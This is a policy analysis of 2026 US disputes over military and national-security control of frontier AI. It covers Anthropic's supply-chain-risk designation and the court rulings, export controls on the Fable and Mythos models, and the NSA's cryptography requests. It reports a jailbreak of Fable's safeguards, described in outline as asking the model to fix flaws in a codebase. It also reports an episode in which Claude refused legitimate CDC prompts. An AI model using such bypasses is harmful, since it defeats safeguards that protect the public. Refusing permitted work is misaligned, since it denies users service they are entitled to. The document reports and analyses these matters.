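The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention excludes defence altogether but lets each country choose whether to apply it to national-security work. A December 2023 draft mentioned only "essential" national-security interests, as Constantino and van der Linden note, but the final text dropped the word. A Verfassungsblog article describes the exemption as hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, which continues to apply, doesn't exclude national security.

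South Korea's law avoids the EU's uncertainty about models because it exempts "artificial intelligence" in general, not just AI systems. A developer that made a model solely for the South Korean military would have a clearer claim to the exemption than one that did the same in Europe, though the government still decides by decree what qualifies.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. It excludes defence and national-security instruments but notes that comparable exemptions recur across the sample. These exemptions may make little difference to a frontier developer, because only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU imposed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

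California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on the developers of very large models, whoever their customers are, so selling to the military doesn't by itself exempt a developer from either law. But SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a contract prohibited any disclosure about a classified use, the developer could presumably omit that use from the risk summaries it sends to California, but its other duties would continue. Because the two parties set the contract's terms, they have some control over how much of SB 53 applies.

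## Defence contracts and the dispute over "any lawful use"

Where civilian AI law does not apply, military use is still limited by the supplier's contract, the military's own directives and general law, such as the US Constitution and the laws of war. A developer has a direct say only in the contract. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to reduce that influence by demanding any-lawful-use clauses, which let a government customer use a model for anything the law does not forbid. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk, which excludes a supplier's products from defence systems on security grounds. Anthropic challenged the designation under two statutes, winning one case and losing the other.

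### What the clause permits

How much an any-lawful-use clause permits depends on what the law forbids, and few American laws deal specifically with military AI. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons in general. The main rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with testing and, for many such weapons, approval by senior officials. It does not require a person to approve each strike. Because the directive is department policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

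Presidential memoranda are no more secure, because a later president can replace them at will. President Biden issued one on AI and national security in October 2024, with a framework that listed prohibited uses. Pentagon policy moved away from such limits in January 2026, when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that rejected "Utopian Idealism" and required officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract through which the department buys AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

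Surveillance has firmer legal limits. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a court order before the government can target someone inside the United States. But agencies can buy location records and similar data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant. Before AI, it took many analysts to turn such data into a picture of one person's life, which limited how many people an agency could watch. A model removes much of that limit without any change in the law.

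Suppose a military intelligence unit bought location data from ten million American phones and asked a model to identify everyone who had attended a protest. Government lawyers might conclude that this was legal. The unit could then go ahead under an any-lawful-use clause, but not under a contract that banned mass surveillance of Americans. If the unit tapped those phones without a legally required warrant, it would breach both contracts. The contracts differ only over uses that are legal, or that government lawyers think are legal.

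The clause also affects who decides whether a use is allowed. A supplier whose contract lists banned uses can complain of a breach even when the customer broke no law. Under an any-lawful-use clause, the supplier has to argue that the use was illegal, and the government's own lawyers judge that first. If the work is classified, the question may never reach a court.

A list of banned uses is also hard to enforce. Anthropic told the California court that it could not see the department's prompts and that its usage policy for military work was purely contractual. Such a restriction relies on the customer following it or on someone telling the supplier about a breach.

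### From the 2025 contract to the February deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon has had a version called Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than its commercial customers get, allowing uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans throughout.

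The Pentagon did not treat these bans as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google and xAI received awards with the same ceiling that month, and OpenAI had received one in June.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans.

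Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given how grave a mistake could be. That judgement about the product could change as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Better models would make that problem worse, so only a change in the law could resolve it.

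According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, Anthropic's leaders offered a compromise in December 2025 under which the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a ban. Michael later described this as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander would understandably not want to have to call a supplier during an operation.

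Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", or the department would designate it a supply-chain risk. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation would treat Claude as a danger to national security, while using the Act would treat it as essential to national security.

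Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He had also repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

### The February orders and the March designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply-chain-risk designation and told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, the instruction would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

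Agencies outside defence complied, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that, if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it the next day. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The department nevertheless ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

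The determination relied on two statutes, both of which Congress wrote to keep compromised technology out of government systems:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defence measure | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
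| Products at issue | Technology for national-security systems | Information technology that agencies and their contractors use |
| Less intrusive measures | Secretary must find that none is reasonably available | Agency head must find that none is reasonably available |
| Court that decided | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, which alone can hear such cases |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

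Neither statute gives the Pentagon power to end a supplier's business with the rest of the economy. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

### The California ruling

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin suspended the orders and the designation under section 3252, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, but held that the further penalties it had imposed, and its reasons for them, were illegal.

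The first ground was free speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech. It argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term created the risk, regardless of what the company said in public.

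Lin rejected this for several reasons. The two bans had been in place for two years while the department cleared and praised Anthropic. Officials raised a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public. The department also said in its court filings that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, in which case signing the clause would not have removed the supposed risk.

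The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's public statement of 26 February both criticised the department and refused its terms, and the reaction the next day could have been a response to either. A memorandum by Michael, the only analysis behind the designation, is much more damaging to the government. Michael wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because the company had become "increasingly hostile" through the press, but a supplier's press statements have little to do with whether its software works.

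Lin also held that the department had violated Anthropic's right to due process. Officials had given the company no chance to answer the security allegations before acting on them, and had shown no urgent need to skip that step. Advance notice might have helped Anthropic answer the warning in Michael's memorandum that it could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it.

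Lin decided that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that the designation was arbitrary. The record did not describe what less intrusive measures the department had considered. The government conceded that it had made procedural errors, and that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that contractors end all business with Anthropic. Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that the president's order violated the separation of powers.

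### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Washington appeals court was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the department obtains vital AI technology during an active military conflict.

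The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), case No. 26-1049, upheld that designation in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. These words do not require a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it.
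2. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things. These restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once.
3. A recent dispute over a military operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.
4. The department could therefore reasonably find a risk. In the court's words, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

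The third step concerns the American operation on 3 January 2026 to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about its technology's role in the operation. Anthropic put these reports into the record but suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. In the California case, neither side disputed that Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

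The second step also looks weaker given the California record. The government's main example there was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some prompts in 2025. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The episode shows that safeguards can block legitimate government work, but it is little evidence of how the military version would behave in an operation.

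Anthropic also told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old models "trapped in amber". This is a better argument than the claim that Anthropic could shut down a deployed model, which the government had largely abandoned in California. But Lin noted in her order that the department tests each new version and decides when to deploy it. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. AI's unpredictability is a reason for caution with every supplier, so it doesn't explain why only Anthropic received the label.

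The majority let the department exclude Claude completely, reasoning that checking each contractor's use of it would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty. It also found that any error over advance notice was harmless, because the department sent its supporting material on 19 March, considered Anthropic's response and refused on 3 June to reverse its decision.

On free speech, the majority concluded that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. Lin had considered a somewhat different question: whether the department was punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly during the negotiations. A government could be indifferent to a company's views on AI regulation and still want to punish it for embarrassing officials. Even so, the two courts disagree about whether the refusal alone explains the department's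 actions.

The D.C. Circuit's and Lin's readings of the statutes are easier to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, which requires an "adversary". Congress used broader language in 2018, and the majority read it broadly.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of section 4713. The word "manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, and Henderson read it as covering the same kind of conduct, intentional subversion by deceptive means. Under her reading, a supplier that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes would fall outside the definition.

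Henderson also pointed out that if a supplier "manipulates" its product by enforcing a contract limit, any supplier willing to enforce limits is by definition a security risk. Whoever replaced Anthropic would then have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Each side has a fair argument from the wording. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item in the list, which suggests that it chose not to require malice for the rest. But if "manipulate" means skilfully controlling a product, then every software company manipulates its products, and the other words in the list are nearly redundant. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and that Congress's own statements point to different threats. Legislative history is more useful than usual when a word has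 both a neutral and a sinister meaning, though it does not decide the question.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee Anthropic a win. The case was still open in November 2026.

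For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Lin's ruling blocks the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties. The government had appealed Lin's earlier injunction in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Further appeals could change either result.

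### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The government's case is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary or cut the department's budget, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. If suppliers set their own limits, an army with ten AI suppliers might have to follow ten private codes of conduct, and each company could change its code when it renewed its contract. AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't become part of military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations.

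The majority also worried that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A soldier who relies on a model for navigation or targeting has no time to resolve a dispute over the supplier's terms. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority considered it the job of the president and the secretary to balance this danger against the dangers of unrestricted AI.

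Anthropic's case starts from ordinary freedom of contract. A manufacturer can decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and the buyer can go elsewhere. The supplier may also know more than the buyer about where the product fails. Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons therefore has some force even for people who think private companies should have no say in military policy, because a supplier can warn that its product is unreliable without claiming authority over troops.

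Its position on surveillance is harder to defend on those grounds. Anthropic was objecting to something Claude might do well, because it thought the law was out of date. Opponents can reply that Congress should decide when the law is out of date. But Anthropic was declining to help with such surveillance, and it had offered to leave. It wasn't trying to stop the government from carrying it out with another company's model or a model of its own.

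Thayer, Lin and Anthropic all accept that the department may stop buying Claude and that a supplier may refuse to sell. The remaining dispute is whether the government may also label the supplier a security risk and make other contractors drop it. The accountability argument is a good reason to let the department stop buying, because the military needs to know what it can rely on. It is a weaker reason for penalizing the supplier further, particularly when the other contractors use Claude for work far removed from combat. The majority answered that checking each of those uses would take too long, which is plausible in wartime but would also justify a total exclusion in almost any case.

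The accountability argument also assumes that elected officials have decided what the military may do. For autonomous weapons, the executive branch wrote the main rule and can change it. Congress has mostly not decided whether the military may use AI to analyse purchased data. An any-lawful-use clause allows such analysis unless a law prohibits it. The supplier's ban blocks it until Congress decides, although nobody elected the supplier to make that choice either.

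### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. The January instruction applies to all of the department's contracts for AI services, so Google, xAI and any other developer that signs a new one can expect the same clause. A rival that accepts it gains the business Anthropic loses, so competition again discourages self-restraint, and here the customer adds to the pressure.

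OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected two principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. These sound very close to the limits over which Anthropic had lost its contract. Altman also said the department already reflected both principles in law and policy, which may explain why it could accept them. A term that repeats existing law adds little restriction on the government, whereas Anthropic wanted its bans to apply even to uses the law did not address.

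OpenAI also said it would keep technical safeguards on its models. In an internal memo leaked to the press, Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater". His assessment is hardly neutral, since he runs a direct competitor and was writing on the day Anthropic lost its federal business. But trained or technical safeguards can limit use in a way a contract can't, because they work even when the supplier can't see what the customer is doing.

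The D.C. Circuit's reasoning makes such safeguards legally risky. If a supplier's reasons don't matter, a model that OpenAI or Google has trained to refuse certain requests could also "deny" the department a function. The department might tolerate refusals from a supplier it trusts, but it could stop doing so, which gives developers a reason to remove safeguards before anyone asks. CCIA warns that the ruling creates uncertainty for commercial technology firms seeking national-security work. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers compete with it.

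### Putting the limits in a statute

Congress could settle much of this dispute by changing which uses are lawful. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would limit the Pentagon's use of AI for autonomous killing, mass surveillance of Americans and launching nuclear weapons.

If Congress made a use illegal, the any-lawful-use clause would not cover it, and no company's contract could permit it. Anthropic would no longer lose business to a less cautious rival over that use, and the government could no longer object that a private company was making military policy. The ban would also cover models the Pentagon built for itself, to which no supplier's terms apply.

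The effect of a law would depend heavily on its wording. A law requiring "appropriate" human judgement over weapons would add little to Directive 3000.09, except that the executive could not repeal the requirement. Requiring a person to approve each target would restrict the military much more, and might rule out defences against missiles that arrive too fast for anyone to react. A ban on "mass" surveillance would lead to arguments about how many people count as a mass, so a rule on what agencies may do with purchased data might be easier to apply.

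Violations of a statute would still be hard to detect, because neither the supplier nor the public can see into a classified network. Congress's intelligence and armed services committees can demand classified information, and inspectors general can investigate from inside the agencies. These powers are stronger than a supplier's right to complain about a breach it will probably never hear of, but they depend on legislators and inspectors being willing to use them.

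## National-security powers that restrict developers

In February 2026 the Defense Department penalised Anthropic on national-security grounds for putting too many limits on its models. In June the Commerce Department, also citing national security, ordered the company to restrict two of them further. Within hours of the order, no customer anywhere could use either model, although Congress had passed no frontier safety law and the European Commission could not yet enforce its rules on AI models.

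### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable to the public with filters that block hacking requests, and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive work. A person close to the company said that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

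Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to have a licence to export either model to any country or to give it to any "foreign person", "wherever located". That covered both a French customer in Paris and a French engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

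Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not tell which users were American. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that people sign up with an email address and can disguise their location. Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that an order like this could also cover this indirect access. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening.

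The letter mentioned a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but not what they might do with them. Officials separately told Anthropic about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major Anthropic investor, had found it. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could give users a working cyber weapon. By his account, which Rozenshtein describes, the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable.

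In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow because it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company argued that no developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, so applying the directive's standard across the industry would halt new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

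In one case, Amazon's researchers had obtained code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later tested other models on the same task, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. These are the company's own tests, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already signed an open letter supporting its position.

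If Anthropic is right, blocking this jailbreak denied foreign intelligence services very little. Officials might still have reasonably feared that one bypass meant there were worse ones to find. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House requested the evaluations behind the order and asked whether officials had tested other models against the same standard. Outsiders need that information to judge which side had the better case.

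Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some people suspected the administration was punishing Anthropic again. Hegseth's public celebration of the order made that more plausible. But Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. DW reported that OpenAI did so at the government's request, which suggests a wider concern about powerful models. OpenAI complied with that request, whereas Anthropic, by Sacks's account, refused one before it received the order.

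### What Anthropic agreed to

Also on 26 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let selected American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos again. The organisations numbered more than 100, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Washington Examiner reported in *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* that Lutnick kept the right to change the licence requirements. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

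By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask the main model to do. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

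No frontier safety statute required these promises. Ten days before the order, the president had signed an executive order that made cooperation on new releases voluntary. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, so it might have made some of the promises anyway. But it made them while Commerce was keeping its best product off the market, which gave the government much more leverage than a voluntary scheme would.

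### When using a model counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use another item. People can share this information with foreigners without sending it abroad, so the regulations include a rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a chip designer in Texas shows controlled drawings to a Canadian colleague on a work visa, the company has exported them to Canada.

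Lawyers questioned all three conditions for the order to be lawful: the regulations had to cover the models, giving people access had to count as exporting them, and Commerce needed a legal basis for requiring a licence.

Rozenshtein distinguishes controls on a model's weights, on its outputs and on access to it. The weights are the easiest to treat as technology, but customers never receive them, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some needed to fix the jailbreak. Outputs might also count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That theory could cover instructions for an attack, but not a translated letter or a recipe.

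The Commerce Department's letter named the models themselves. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, found that the department had never before treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also didn't identify any controlled item that the models were needed to make or use.

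The weakest part of Commerce's case was treating remote use as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review adds that, under a 2016 rule, "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or code.

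In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. This suggests legislators thought existing law didn't cover remote use, although they sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt.

Commerce could reply that access can reveal the technology through distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to reverse-engineering a compiled program, which is also possible but laborious, and the deemed-export rule does not cover compiled programs. The comparison helps Anthropic, but the company has itself warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract capabilities through distillation. Because distillation takes so many questions, it is a better argument for limiting bulk use than for banning a single question from an ordinary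 user abroad.

One of the two legal grounds Commerce cited for requiring a licence was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The House members asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process in the same section.

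The second, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for that concern, but found no precedent for covering every foreign person. The order also left Americans free to use the models. This weakens one defence the department could offer, that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily pose online as a customer in Canada, because the officer could pose as an American just as easily.

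Supporters of the order put more weight on speed. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes the view that officials should stop a possible leak first and settle the technical merits later. This is sensible if the danger is real and the suspension is short, but harder to accept if nobody has to prove the danger afterwards.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded Commerce's authority. The department withdrew the order a week later. Such lawsuits are difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual statute for challenging federal agencies. A challenger generally has to show that the department went beyond its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

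### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Export controls stop a developer from supplying a model, while the Defense Production Act of 1950 can make a company supply something the government wants. In February, Hegseth threatened to use the act to obtain Claude without restrictions, but then chose the supply-chain-risk designation instead.

The act's main power, in section 101, lets the president require a company to accept and perform contracts needed for national defence ahead of its other work. If Anthropic had only enough chips to serve either a bank or the army, the president could require it to serve the army first. The section also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence.

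It is less clear that the president could use the act to remove a supplier's restrictions. Under Commerce's regulations, a supplier can generally reject a priority order if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic could argue that its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance were regular terms and that it had never sold Claude without them. The government could reply that Anthropic had already given the Pentagon looser terms than its other customers, so its terms were negotiable. It could also rely on the broader allocation power.

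The government would have a stronger argument for overriding the limits on military use in Anthropic's contract than for forcing the company to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests. Retraining would require Anthropic to make a product it doesn't sell, and the company could also object on free-speech grounds. The Pentagon might not have needed a new model, because the limits were only contract terms.

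The Defense Production Act can also help with safety, because it lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

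### The request to pause cryptography research

By late 2026 the government was also trying to influence what developers did with unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had, while testing such models, found mathematical flaws in some of the encryption that internet traffic relies on. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat. The flaws do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

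The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, had asked the companies to pause this research. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all done so, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei (2026) was less certain in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that every company had complied.

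In their joint statement, the companies did not mention a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. A company could believe that and still pause when the NSA asks, so the statement doesn't contradict the reports.

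Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering stricter rules. These might require security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency the first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's Altman supported the government's role, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue".

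There is a strong case for keeping a weakness secret until it is fixed. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that officials feared China might steal the work. But the NSA also gathers intelligence by eavesdropping, so it has a reason to keep a weakness secret while it can exploit it. In this case it publicly urged a quick move to safer encryption, earlier than the companies had expected. That is good evidence that it put defence first, though a right to see such findings first would let it choose differently next time.

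VandeHei describes a broader practice in which the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows their release. He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" but doesn't name them. If this is accurate, the United States has had a form of pre-release control that no statute describes. Outsiders can't tell what standard a model has to meet, or whether the reviews consider anything besides security.

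### How firmly these powers bind

The four questions about whether a duty binds give different answers for each power:

| | Export-control order | Defense Production Act order | NSA request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it apply? | Yes for weights, disputed for remote use | Yes for priority supply, disputed for removing restrictions | No public legal duty |
| Can the authority detect a breach? | Easily if a banned model stays online, less easily inside the company | Easily, because the government is the customer | With difficulty |
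| Does a breach cost more than it gains? | Almost certainly | Probably, because of possible prison terms | Unclear |
| Who can waive it? | The commerce secretary | The president | The agency |

An export-control order applies to an American developer's model in every foreign market, so the developer can't avoid it by withdrawing from one country. The June order also applied inside Anthropic, where it barred foreign employees from using the models. The EU AI Act's coverage of internal use is much less certain. But the order applied to only one company. American rivals could keep selling models that, according to Anthropic, had the same disputed capability, and Commerce had no comparable power over a Chinese developer.

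Anyone abroad could have checked whether Fable was still answering questions. Catching an American forwarding its answers to a foreigner would have been much harder, and R Street notes that the order did not forbid this. Cryptography research is even harder to monitor, because it happens inside the companies and the NSA depends largely on what they report.

Even a very rich company has strong reasons to obey an export order. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Commerce can also take away a company's right to export, which would threaten all its foreign revenue. The Defense Production Act's maximum fine for refusing a priority order is only $10,000, but executives can go to prison for up to a year. An NSA request has no stated penalty, but after June any developer that refuses one has to consider whether a formal order will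 follow.

The main weakness of these powers is how easily an official can waive them. Lutnick imposed the June controls with one letter and lifted them 18 days later, without a vote in Congress or published criteria. An official with that much discretion can be too lenient with a favoured company or too harsh with a disliked one. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and so had good reason to avoid open hostility with the administration. Such incentives give officials influence over a developer even when no order is in force.

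Secrecy makes such discretion harder to check. Commerce does not publish "is informed" letters, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. The public learned of the Anthropic letter because Anthropic announced it and reporters obtained a copy. If a developer had quietly accepted the same terms before a release, its rivals might never have learned what the government required.

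The Commerce Department could reduce these problems by publishing a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could list the technical features of concern in a temporary export-control category, so that every developer knows the threshold. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. A published export rule would be fairer than a private letter, but it would still govern only what reaches foreigners. An American criminal could use a model to attack an American hospital without violating the rule, and a developer could comply fully while releasing a model that gives Americans dangerous medical advice.

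## Why governments in a race loosen their own rules

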